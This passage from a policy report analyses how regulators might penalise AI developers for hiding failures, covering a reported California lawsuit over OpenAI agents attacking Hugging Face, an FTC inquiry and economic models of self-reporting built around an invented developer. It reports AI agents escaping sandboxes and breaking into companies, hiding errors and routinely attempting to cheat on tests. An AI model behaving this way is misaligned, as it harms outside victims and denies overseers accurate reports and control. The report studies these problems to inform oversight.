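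OpenAI's response mostly addresses the failure. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the agents' behaviour. He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. In a longer statement, quoted in Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026), he said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information with it.

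The point about other laboratories gives OpenAI some defence against the claim of unsafe testing, because a court may hesitate to call it unusually careless if every careful developer has the same trouble. It is no defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because escapes at other companies do not make OpenAI's promises of secure testing true. The two sides contradict each other on whether OpenAI stonewalled, and the court can compare the subpoenas with what OpenAI sent.

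### What California could collect

The state is suing under two general laws. One lets it ask a court to stop a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The other, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

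This rate is much lower than the $1 million per violation allowed under SB 53, which the same attorney general enforces. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half the SB 53 maximum for a single violation.

The total could be far higher, though, because courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted violations by the number of misleading communications. If a court found that OpenAI had given a misleading assurance about testing to 100,000 customers and counted each customer once, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant. Because an escape happens once but a company can repeat a false assurance to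 everybody who uses its products, a law that sets the same maximum penalty for every violation may punish the false assurance much more heavily than the failure.

A penalty under California's Unfair Competition Law would not punish lies in particular, however, because the state can prove a practice fraudulent by showing only that it was likely to deceive the public. OpenAI could therefore owe the same penalty for a promise it sincerely believed as for one it knew to be false. California has chosen a law that mostly spares it from proving what a company knew, which is harder.

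Federal hacking law offered prosecutors little help with the failure itself. As Fischer and Presta explained, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The most familiar charge for a break-in may therefore fit none of these cases, while laws against misleading customers fit several fairly easily.

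### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* that the commission wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials, and planned to compel top executives to testify.

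The request for marketing materials suggests that the commission plans to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. It has not yet accused either company of anything. If it did find deception, its main consumer protection statute would generally not let it fine a company for a first offence. The commission usually obtains an order against the company, then seeks fines if the company breaks it. A developer with no earlier order could therefore pay less in federal fines for a first deceptive claim about safety than Cruise paid for one incomplete report.

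### The Midas Project's allegation

The only public accusation based squarely on SB 53 comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as a watchdog on AI companies. In September 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Forlini (2026) set out the argument in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI published the safety framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give the model a risk tier from one to three for each kind. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

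OpenAI did publish risk evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra, but under an older internal document, its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that the older document has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just highlighted. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said that the newer document explains how its practices line up with legal requirements.

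By this report's definitions, the alleged omission is a failure, not a deception. A company that skips a promised assessment has broken a safety duty, and anyone can see that the assessment is missing. It would be a deception if OpenAI had done the assessment, disliked the result and told the state that no assessment existed, but the Midas Project's published allegation does not claim this. If California agreed with the Midas Project on all three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

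The allegation is unusual because it needs little evidence from inside the company. The Midas Project only had to compare OpenAI's framework with the documents OpenAI published with each model. This comparison makes a missing assessment easy to catch. A false one is much harder to catch, because the Midas Project would have had nothing to object to if the developer had invented a reassuring tier for Astra.

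### Disclosures without an accusation

Some of what the public knows came from companies that nobody had yet accused. The clearest example is Anthropic's review of its own test records. The victims it reached had noticed nothing, so discovery was unlikely without Anthropic's help, and the company had much to lose by coming forward. It may have acted partly to get ahead of questions that were bound to follow OpenAI's disclosure.

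In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected behaviour under a new framework for reporting when its models act against their developers' intentions. In some of them, AI systems had hidden errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). OpenAI disclosed these incidents rather than concealing them, but it chose which ones to publish. The state later reported more than 80 incidents, compared with 27 made public, which suggests that such a choice can leave out many incidents.

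Fischer and Presta reported that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to say so publicly, and did so only because The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. A company may tell the victims long before it tells anyone else, but the episode shows how much the timing of a voluntary disclosure can depend on whether a journalist is about to publish.

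Companies that disclosed their own incidents have not obviously benefited. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of theirs before they received the FTC's demands of 14 October. The figure of 80 that Bonta repeated when announcing the lawsuit came from OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI answered as little as it could, and Bonta did not sue it merely for answering a question. But developers' lawyers will read the complaint and notice that an honest count became the headline. They will also notice that SB 53 does not guarantee a smaller fine to a developer that gives one.

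## How large must the penalty for hiding be to make a developer report?

An extra penalty for hiding a failure has to offset the chance that nobody finds out and the company pays nothing. The size needed depends mostly on how likely a hidden failure is to be discovered and how much the company would lose from publicity even without a fine. Under some reasonable assumptions, the penalty would have to be hundreds of millions of dollars, far above the maximum fines in current state laws.

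### The expected penalty

The calculation starts from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Both the size of the punishment and the chance of receiving it matter to them, and the expected penalty is the two multiplied together. If a company has a 10% chance of paying a $1 million fine, its expected penalty is $100,000.

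Economists call people risk-neutral if they care only about the expected penalty and not about the risk itself. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine and a 1% chance of a $10 million fine deter such people equally well. The second costs the state less, because catching and convicting offenders takes police officers, judges and juries, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. Becker concluded that if all offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and give those few very large fines.

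Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States found that the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. Becker concluded from his model that real offenders like taking risks, rather than being risk-neutral. If AI executives resembled them, doubling the chance of discovery would discourage hiding more than doubling the penalty would.

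### The price of a confession

Offenders in Becker's model cannot confess. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School added that option in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They begin with risk-neutral people who can each do something harmful and who differ in how much they would gain from it. A regulator examines some of them at random. Each examination costs money and always reveals the truth, while fines cost nothing to collect. Anyone who confesses pays a separate, smaller fine and is not examined.

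People in this model confess if the fine for confessing is no larger than the expected penalty for staying silent. Suppose Ostrel, the imaginary developer, has a 10% chance of paying a $1 million fine if it says nothing. If the regulator charges $99,000 for a confession, Ostrel saves an expected $1,000 by confessing. The expected cost of an escape falls only from $100,000 to $99,000, so Ostrel has almost as much reason to prevent one. Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that a regulator can obtain confessions this way without weakening deterrence. They noted that it also holds for accidents, where a company can reduce the risk of harm but not eliminate it.

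They identified two savings. The first is in enforcement, because a regulator doesn't need to examine anyone who has confessed. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have had a failure and the regulator examines a tenth of all companies that haven't confessed. It carries out 100 examinations if none confess and 90 if all 100 do. The saving is larger when the regulator knows what happened but not who did it, since one confession ends the search. The public knew that Hugging Face had been attacked, but not by whom, until OpenAI identified the agents responsible.

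Second, confessing reduces a company's risk. It pays a known sum instead of facing the chance of a much larger one, which is a benefit if it dislikes uncertainty.

Kaplow and Shavell mentioned that early news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, but they did not count the value of what other companies learn from a confession. For AI, that learning may be the main benefit, so a regulator has reason to offer more for a report than they recommended.

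Their discount is already large. In the example, Ostrel's fine falls by about 90%, because it had a 90% chance of paying nothing. The discount must be larger when the regulator knows less, so it should shrink as evidence accumulates. Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts that authorities offered were often too small. Some authorities have since made them too large. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026) describes a programme that spares companies prosecution and all financial penalties if they report and cooperate, even after the media have reported the misconduct. By then a confession may help prosecutors prove their case, but it reveals much less.

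### The penalty for a false confession

A company can also confess to only part of what it did, as Ostrel would by sending the agency a half-truth. Kaplow and Shavell covered this with a second model in which people report which of several harmful acts they committed. They found the best policy is to set the penalty for lying as high as possible and charge people who tell the truth only the fine for confessing. The high penalty has no cost in their model because nobody ends up paying it, and it lets the regulator examine fewer people.

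Suppose the fine for reporting a serious escape is $10 million and the fine for reporting a minor one is $2 million. If the maximum total penalty for lying is $100 million, the regulator has to examine 10% of companies that report nothing, about 8% of those that report a minor escape and none of those that report a serious one. A company that had a serious escape then expects to lose about $10 million whatever it reports. If the maximum is only $20 million, the regulator has to examine half of the companies that report nothing.

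This is the strongest economic argument for punishing lies more harshly than failures, but it depends on examinations always finding the truth. Stigler (1974) pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first printed in 1970, that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence because it reduces what people gain by obeying the law. Likewise, companies gain less by being honest if a regulator may mistake them for liars.

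### Adding the cost of publicity

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators lose only the fine. A developer also bears a disclosure cost, meaning everything it loses, apart from fines, when a failure becomes known. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes how fear of liability leads companies to bury their own investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It reports signs of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI.

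A disclosure cost makes it much harder to obtain reports. The condition for reporting needs five quantities:

- s, the fine that a company pays after reporting its failure
- f, the fine for the failure if it comes to light another way
- c, the extra penalty for hiding it
- d, the disclosure cost
- p, the detection probability, meaning the chance that a hidden failure comes to light

A company that reports loses s + d for certain. A company that hides loses f + c + d if the failure comes to light and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is p(f + c + d). Reporting is at least as cheap if

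s + d ≤ p(f + c + d).

Rearranging this gives the smallest extra penalty that will work:

c ≥ (s + d)/p − f − d.

Suppose, for illustration, that both fines are $1 million and the disclosure cost is $50 million. A company that reports loses $51 million. If a hidden failure has a 10% chance of being discovered, a company that hides expects to lose $5.1 million without an extra penalty. The extra penalty would have to be $459 million to make the expected losses equal. If the chance of discovery were 50%, it would have to be $51 million.

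When the fine is the same with or without a report, a simpler calculation gives the same figures. The extra penalty has to equal what the company loses by reporting, multiplied by the odds against discovery. At a detection probability of 10%, the odds are nine to one against, and nine times $51 million is $459 million. The table uses the same invented figures, and each of its last two columns changes one of them.

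| Detection probability | Extra penalty needed | If reporting wipes out the $1m fine | If the disclosure cost is $5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $969m | $949m | $114m |
| 10% | $459m | $449m | $54m |
| 25% | $153m | $149m | $18m |
| 50% | $51m | $49m | $6m |
| 90% | $5.7m | $4.6m | $0.7m |

Forgiving the fine barely changes the result, because the fine is only about 2% of what the company loses by reporting. Without an extra penalty for hiding, the regulator would have to pay the company about $45 million to report if the chance of detection were 10%. Kaplow and Shavell ruled out such rewards in their model and noted that regulators do not pay them in practice.

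Reducing the disclosure cost has a much larger effect. If it falls from $50 million to $5 million, the necessary penalty at 10% falls from $459 million to $54 million. California reduces this cost somewhat by exempting incident reports from its public-records law, but the exemption doesn't change what a company may have to tell victims or shareholders.

The formula assumes that publicity costs the company the same whether it reports the failure or someone else exposes it. Exposure may well cost more, because customers also learn that the company hid the failure. If the publicity from exposure cost $100 million instead of $50 million, the penalty needed at a 10% chance of detection would fall to $409 million, still hundreds of times the fine for the failure.

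The formula also treats the company as one person, but the vice-president who decides whether to report an escape may lose a bonus by reporting it and pay none of the fine for hiding it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, found that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties on both companies and managers.

### What existing fines could achieve

With an extra penalty of $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California, Ostrel, the company in the example, would report only if a hidden failure had about a 98% chance of coming to light. If Ostrel stayed silent and then denied the escape, the state could count two extra violations, worth up to $2 million, and the required chance would fall to 96%. New York and Illinois could add up to $6 million if a court applied their higher limit to both, lowering the required chance to 89%. Few hidden failures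 are that likely to come to light, so on these figures the state laws give a company that would lose a lot of money by disclosing almost no financial reason to report.

The daily fines in the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, come closer to what the formula requires. A company that stayed silent for a year would risk an extra $365 million, so it would do better to report if the chance of discovery were above about 12%.

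Suppose the European Commission fined a developer with a turnover of €10 billion only €1 million if it reported a failure, but the maximum of €300 million if it hid the same failure. If publicity cost the developer €50 million whether it reported or was caught, reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of detection was above about 15%. A law with the same maximum fine for failing and for hiding the failure can therefore give developers a strong reason to report, as long as the regulator uses the full range of fines. But the Commission is not required to do so, and companies have to guess what it will do.

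All these results depend on p, which a regulator cannot measure directly because nobody can count the failures that stay hidden. The company bases its decision on its own estimate of p, and Kaplow and Shavell listed underestimating the risk among the reasons violators stay silent. A regulator can also try to raise p, such as by protecting employees who speak up. In the example, raising p from 10% to 25% would have the same effect as adding $306 million in penalties.

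### The effect on care

A larger penalty for hiding also gives a company more reason to prevent failures. With no extra penalty and a detection probability of 10%, Ostrel would hide an escape and expect to lose $5.1 million. With an extra penalty of $459 million, it would expect to lose $51 million whether it hid the escape or reported it. Suppose a monitoring system costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an escape from 10% to 5%. Without the extra penalty, the system saves Ostrel an expected $255,000 a year, less than it costs. With the penalty, it saves an expected $2.55 million.

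Kaplow and Shavell's regulator obtains confessions by lowering the fine for people who confess, and deterrence stays the same. Here the regulator makes hiding more expensive, so the company can no longer avoid most of the cost of its failure by keeping quiet. Most of the $51 million comes from publicity, and the regulator collects only the $1 million fine. This approach may hurt AI companies and their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models companies that supply AI and companies that use it, found that audits and fines raise spending on safety but reduce profits, which might slow adoption.

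Forgiveness weakens that reason most when the fine is most of what a company would lose. Admati and colleagues found that discounts for companies that report themselves can increase the harm to society where deterrence is already weak and misconduct is profitable. Their finding concerns misconduct that managers choose for profit, so it applies more to a developer that saves money by not checking its sandbox than to one whose careful checks missed something.

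Self-reporting can also change how often a regulator inspects. In *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, Rablen and Samuel (2021) extended earlier models, which assumed many small competing companies, to markets with a few large ones. Accepting self-reports always left society better off overall, but the regulator sometimes chose to inspect less, and companies then took less care. This happened in markets with few competitors if inspections cost the same for companies of any size, and in markets with many competitors if larger companies cost more to inspect. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the largest are probably the most expensive to inspect, so self-reporting may not make AI companies less careful. However, Rablen and Samuel were modelling factory pollution, and they assumed that inspectors reliably find it.

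### Keeping something in reserve

Setting an enormous fine to deter failures would also make hiding them more attractive. In the example, with a detection probability of 10%, each extra $1 million on the fine for a failure, whether or not the developer reports it, raises the necessary penalty for hiding by $9 million. If the fine were already as much as a company could pay, a regulator could add no further penalty for hiding.

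Stigler called the general principle marginal deterrence. A person who has decided to commit an offence still chooses how serious to make it, so each more serious offence must bring a harsher punishment. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. Becker had based the limit on punishments on the value that offenders gain from their crimes. Stigler doubted that society places any value on a murderer's gains, and argued that punishments have to leave room for harsher ones for worse crimes.

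The principle also applies to different kinds of deception. Suppose the law imposed the same $459 million penalty on a company whose report was a day late and on one that lied and wiped its logs. Once Ostrel had missed the deadline, confessing would cost it $510 million for certain, while staying silent would cost an expected $51 million. It would have no reason to come forward, and wiping the logs would not increase its penalty.

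If the penalty grows with time, a company that misses the deadline can still save money by reporting, at least for a while. Suppose the fine were $2 million for each day of silence and Ostrel thought there was a 10% chance that somebody would expose the escape after a year. Silence would cost it an expected $78 million. A late report would cost $51 million plus $2 million for each day since the deadline, so reporting would remain cheaper for 13 days. After that, the fine for lateness would discourage a report unless the regulator capped it for companies that came forward. The law would still need a separate penalty for destroying evidence.

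### Developers with different chances of being caught

The chance of detection varies by company and by failure. If Ostrel's agents break into a company with good security staff, the victim may trace them within days. If they only disable a safeguard on Ostrel's own machines, perhaps nobody outside Ostrel will ever know. With an extra penalty of $100 million and the other figures unchanged, a company would report failures that had more than about a one in three chance of coming to light, and hide the rest.

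Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, found that when some violators are more likely to be caught than others, the best policy is to encourage reports from those likely to be caught rather than from everyone. A fine that is right for the average violator is too heavy for them because they are much more likely to pay it, and a lower fine for reporting corrects this.

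That conclusion is more worrying for AI, because the regulator would mostly hear about failures that were going to become public anyway. A company could most easily keep quiet about unnoticed break-ins like Anthropic's. In the example, the extra penalty for hiding would have to exceed $5 billion to make a company report a failure that had only a 1% chance of coming to light. To learn about such failures, a regulator would have to find them itself or make reporting them much less costly.

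Reports also help to limit the damage when a company can clean up after a violation. In Innes (1999), *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, companies that report always make worthwhile repairs, while those that hide make them only if caught. It also costs a regulator nothing extra to set a harsher penalty for companies that hide, and the harsher penalty lets it inspect less often.

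Ostrel's most important repair is telling the booking company to change its passwords. Ostrel could close the open route without anyone noticing, so it might do that even while hiding the escape. But warning the booking company would reveal the escape, and the longer Ostrel stays silent, the more time someone has to use the passwords.

### The gap between reporting and hiding

A company may hide a failure even when the law punishes hiding it more harshly than the failure itself. Suppose a law fines a failure $1 million and adds $10 million for hiding it. If disclosure would cost the company another $50 million and the chance of detection is 10%, reporting costs $51 million. Hiding costs an expected $6.1 million, which is 10% of the $61 million in fines and disclosure costs, so the company hides the failure.

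Suppose another law has no penalty for hiding. It fines a company $600 million for a failure, but only $1 million if the company reports it first. Reporting still costs $51 million, while hiding now costs an expected $65 million, so the company reports. The gap between the two fines is $599 million under this law and $10 million under the first.

The second law would also charge a company $600 million if it had never noticed its failure. That would give companies a strong reason to read their logs, but it would punish an honest company that had looked for failures and missed one as heavily as a company that had lied.

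## How can heavy penalties for deception backfire?

A penalty large enough to make a company better off reporting its failures also affects what it does before it has anything to report and after it has lied. Economists and lawyers have found several ways such a penalty can leave regulators knowing less than before.

### Money spent on hiding

The reporting formula treats the chance of discovery as fixed, but a company can spend money to lower it. In the earlier example, Ostrel faces a $1 million fine whether or not it reports, a disclosure cost of $50 million, and a 10% chance that a hidden escape comes to light. Without an extra penalty, halving that chance saves Ostrel an expected $2.55 million. An extra penalty of $459 million, which should be just enough to make Ostrel report, raises that saving to $25.5 million. If halving the chance costs $10 million, hiding costs Ostrel an expected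 $35.5 million in total, compared with $51 million for reporting, so Ostrel hides. An extra penalty of $969 million would make it report again, unless it found a cheap way to lower the chance further.

Money that offenders spend on avoiding detection benefits nobody else. Malik (1990) concluded in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that, because of this waste, the highest possible fine is not always the best one. This conclusion qualified Becker's case for catching few offenders and fining them heavily.

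Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, applied the same reasoning to penalties for the cover-up itself. These penalties discourage some people from hiding a crime, but they give those who still hide it more reason to hide the cover-up too. If Ostrel wipes its logs, it also has to delete the record of the wiping and agree on a story about why the logs are missing. In theory, the law should punish the cover-up more than the crime, and the cover-up of the cover-up even more. Sanchirico thought this impossible in practice because courts cannot tell the layers apart. American sentencing guidelines even suggested lighter punishment for the later layers.

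Sanchirico proposed making hiding less effective. Investigators can question witnesses without letting them consult notes, which makes an invented story hard to keep straight. They can also offer deals to employees who have kept copies of documents, so that a company never knows whether it has destroyed the last one. A law could require AI developers to store their agents' logs with an outside body, so that wiping Ostrel's own machines would achieve little. Sanchirico would keep penalties for cover-ups but rely on them less than the law relies on penalties for crimes such as theft.

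Heavy fines for failures have the same defect, since they too make a better cover-up worth buying.

### Refusal to look

A company can conceal a failure only if it knows about it. If the law has no penalty for concealment, Ostrel risks little by reading its logs, because it can hide what it finds. With the $459 million penalty, an escape Ostrel finds costs it $51 million, whether it reports the escape or hides it, while one it never notices costs it an expected $5.1 million. Reading the logs may prevent later escapes, but each escape it finds costs Ostrel an extra $45.9 million.

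Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a similar problem in laws that make companies pay for their employees' crimes. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrated it with a company that has to decide whether to monitor its staff. If it doesn't, five employees break the law and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so no fine, however large, would persuade it to monitor.

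Coffee (2022) describes critics who argue that harsh corporate penalties make it more expensive to discover and report a crime, so companies invest less in monitoring. The Coors Brewing Company faced such penalties after an expensive review of its own brewery in Golden, Colorado, found that beer spilled during production was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado sought more than $1 million in fines, although the state would never have known of the violations without the review, according to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000). A company that followed the case might well have put off its own review.

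One solution is to penalise companies for failing to monitor. Suppose that monitoring costs $1 million in Arlen and Kraakman's example, and that a company pays a fine of $2 million per detected offence only if it failed to monitor. It expects to lose $2 million if it doesn't monitor and $1 million if it does, so it monitors. Arlen and Kraakman preferred to reduce the fine for companies that monitor rather than cancel it, so that they would still have a reason to prevent offences. This approach requires courts to know what good monitoring looks like, which will be hard in AI while the methods are changing. But Arlen and Kraakman argued that even a badly defined duty would produce some monitoring, whereas a simple fine might produce none.

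Regulators often cannot tell how hard a company looked for problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed judging this from evidence the regulator can see. The regulator could lower the fine when the company's own investigation records led the regulator to the violation, since a company that never investigated would have no such records. It could also raise the fine for a problem that the company would have fixed if it had known. Ostrel's open route to the internet fits this second test well, because closing it would take minutes and only a company that hadn't checked would leave it open. The test works less well for a flaw that is hard to fix, which a company might leave in place even after finding it.

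The law can also require companies to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena argue that minimum standards for risk assessments would remove the advantage of doing a weak one. In *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, Arlen (2023) proposes stronger duties for company directors to obtain information. Either rule could catch the vice-president who forbids staff to open the logs, even if a court could not prove that he knew what was in them.

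Some evidence suggests that leniency for companies that find their own failures works if it is limited. Guerrero and Innes studied American state laws that rewarded companies for auditing their own pollution, using data from 1989 to 2003. Keeping audit documents confidential and granting limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it, because companies had less reason to prevent pollution. An AI law that waived every consequence for developers that found their own failures could likewise give them less reason to prevent those failures.

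### The second lie

Honesty may cost a company more after it has lied once, just as it may after a missed reporting deadline. Large developers must send California summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Suppose the penalty is $500 million for each false summary. In April, Ostrel would pay $51 million if it reported the escape and an expected $55 million if it lied, but a manager underestimates the chance of discovery and lies.

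Ostrel's next summary is due in July. Telling the truth would now cost the company $551 million, because it would expose April's lie. Lying again would cost an expected $105 million, so Ostrel lies again. By October, telling the truth would cost more than $1 billion.

The law can give companies a period to withdraw a false statement without penalty. If Ostrel could do that in July, telling the truth would again cost $51 million, less than a second lie. Waiving only half of April's penalty would not be enough, because confessing would still cost $301 million.

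Ostrel must also have only a limited time to correct its summary, because otherwise it could lie and wait to see whether anyone became suspicious. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy set limits of this kind for companies that reported their own violations. As Pfaff and Sanchirico describe it, the agency waived the part of the fine that reflected the seriousness of the violation if a company found the problem through systematic auditing, reported it within 10 days without prompting and corrected it within 60. If the company had found the problem some other way, the agency waived 75% of that part. Repeated violations and those that could cause serious harm did not qualify.

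Under federal perjury law, a witness who takes back false testimony during the same proceeding can sometimes avoid prosecution, but generally not once it is clear that the lie will come out. An AI law could set the same condition and allow each company only one correction in a given period.

### Silence about risk

Companies can avoid the penalty for false statements by making fewer statements. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarized the law on the online forum LessWrong after it was signed in September 2025, and set off a debate about this problem. One reader objected that the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The reader thought companies would probably be safer saying nothing in interviews and blog posts than relying on the law's good-faith exception. The incentive to stay silent would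 be strongest for views that went against prevailing opinion, as with COVID-19.

Suppose a podcast host asks Ostrel's head of safety whether its next model could help somebody build a biological weapon. An honest answer might be that it possibly could, but the tests are inconclusive. If later tests gave a clear result, a lawyer could worry that this answer had misled people by sounding too alarming or too reassuring. The lawyer would not have that worry if the head of safety had declined to comment.

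The summary's author replied that developers cannot avoid the subject altogether, because SB 53 also requires them to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments for specific models. The reader answered that the incentive to stay silent would remain wherever the law requires no statement, such as on podcasts and in blog posts. The author agreed but thought the penalty for statements made in bad faith did more good than harm, as long as the required documents were detailed enough. The author thought they probably would be, though that depended on how the state carried out the law.

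The reader's point about podcasts is right, and a larger penalty would strengthen it. But another reader noted that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, so the law may not silence much they would otherwise have said. The loss would matter most if a company's scientists disagreed with its published documents and kept quiet in public. SB 53 gives them some protection by barring developers from retaliating against certain employees who take serious concerns to the state's attorney general or federal authorities.

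A legislature could weaken the incentive to stay silent by reserving the heavy penalty for statements of fact that the speaker knows are false, particularly in required reports and answers to regulators. The penalty would then apply to a lie about whether an agent left its sandbox, but not to a forecast about whether the next model could cause a catastrophe, which can be wrong without being dishonest. SB 53 does not make this distinction, so raising its maximum fine would make silence more attractive to honest people too.

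### Defensive reports

If an omitted report could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and an unnecessary one takes an hour's work, a company will report almost everything. AI models misbehave often enough for this to be a practical problem. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If Ostrel reported every attempt, it would comply with the law, but the regulator might never notice the one report about a break-in. Banks face a similar incentive. American law penalises them for failing to report suspicious transactions, and they file millions of reports a year.

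Companies can also use reports to distract regulators. Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that a company might disclose its milder violations, hoping the regulator would look less closely for the serious ones. A company that had never investigated itself might invent a moderate violation for the same purpose. A penalty for lying would cover the invented violation, but not an accurate report of a minor one unless the company presented that report as complete.

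Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine reports and remove names from them, and reserving the most demanding disclosures for a narrow class of events. A regulator could also revise the list over time, dropping events it has come to understand. With such a list, Ostrel would report thousands of cheating attempts as one figure in a regular summary, and an escape separately. Limiting the penalty to knowing concealment also helps, because a company has less to fear from honestly judging an event too trivial to report.

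Heavy penalties could also drive companies out of voluntary schemes. OpenAI, for example, could abandon the framework under which it published six incidents in September. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. If voluntary statements also carried a risk of heavy penalties, some companies would stop making them.

A legal duty to report serious incidents prevents developers from opting out of disclosing them. Chris Parker, a professor at the University of Virginia whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, compared the problem to product recalls, where a company may know of a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. Parker argued that companies need both incentives to disclose defects and credible consequences if they fail to act. Lawmakers have more reason to keep penalties light for lesser incidents, which companies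 are free to keep to themselves.

### The deterrence trap

Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence, a problem that *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) calls the deterrence trap. In its example, a company with $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of being caught. Deterring it would take a fine of at least $12.5 million, which it could not pay, and threatening it with $50 million would have no more effect. Instalments help little, since a postponed fine costs less than an immediate one.

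The AI failures that are hardest to detect can easily require penalties far larger than a developer's annual revenue. Ostrel would need a $5 billion penalty for a failure with a 1% chance of discovery, which is ten times the annual revenue of a developer that barely qualifies as "large" under California's law.

Courts and prosecutors would probably stop far short of the heaviest penalties. A very large fine also hurts shareholders and employees who had no part in the deception, and Coffee argued that judges refuse to impose such fines for that reason. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after its conviction for destroying documents gave prosecutors another reason for caution. If executives expect the same restraint, a high maximum fine will not deter them much.

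Even a fine that the company could pay may not deter the person who decides. Coffee imagined a crime with a 40% chance of detection, which is too risky for the company. But a manager who has a 50% chance of being fired for missing a profit target may commit it anyway.

Coffee considered penalties other than cash. In an equity fine, a company hands over newly issued shares, so it doesn't need cash and the loss falls more on shareholders than on staff. Courts can also publicise a company's offence or put the company on probation, with conditions on how it operates. An article on the blog Compliance & Enforcement proposes replacing all corporate fines with reforms that the authorities order a company to make. If a developer had lied about its sandbox, a regulator could forbid it to run agent tests until outside engineers had inspected the sandbox.

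Suspensions can hurt far more than fines, as they did at Cruise. But if a regulator also suspended developers that reported honestly, it would discourage reporting. Sometimes it must suspend them anyway, because a dangerous system has to stop operating even if its developer reported the danger. In those cases it could let an honest company resume once the danger had passed, and keep a dishonest one under supervision for longer.

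Personal penalties avoid the limit on what the company can pay, but Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer describe how a company can weaken them. It can give a manager a larger stake in its shares, so that the manager still profits from misconduct that makes the company money, and it can use insurance or indemnities to cover what the manager owes. It is harder to reimburse a manager for prison or a ban from running a company.

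### The careless but candid developer

Suppose Ostrel's agents escape their sandbox in March, June and September. Each time, the company reports the escape fully and accurately the same day but doesn't fix the sandbox, because rebuilding it would delay a launch. In September the agents shut down a hospital network. Another developer has one harmless escape, closes the route within an hour and lies about it. If the law reserved its heaviest penalty for deception, the second developer could be punished far more harshly than Ostrel.

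The example is fairly realistic under existing law. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk, even one it has identified in a system already in use, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Fines for harm can be low in other industries too. Admati and colleagues point out that the California utility PG&E paid only $3.4 million in fines after pleading guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over wildfires that its neglected equipment had caused. Cruise paid more than half as much, $2.1 million, in fines for incomplete reports about a crash that its victim survived.

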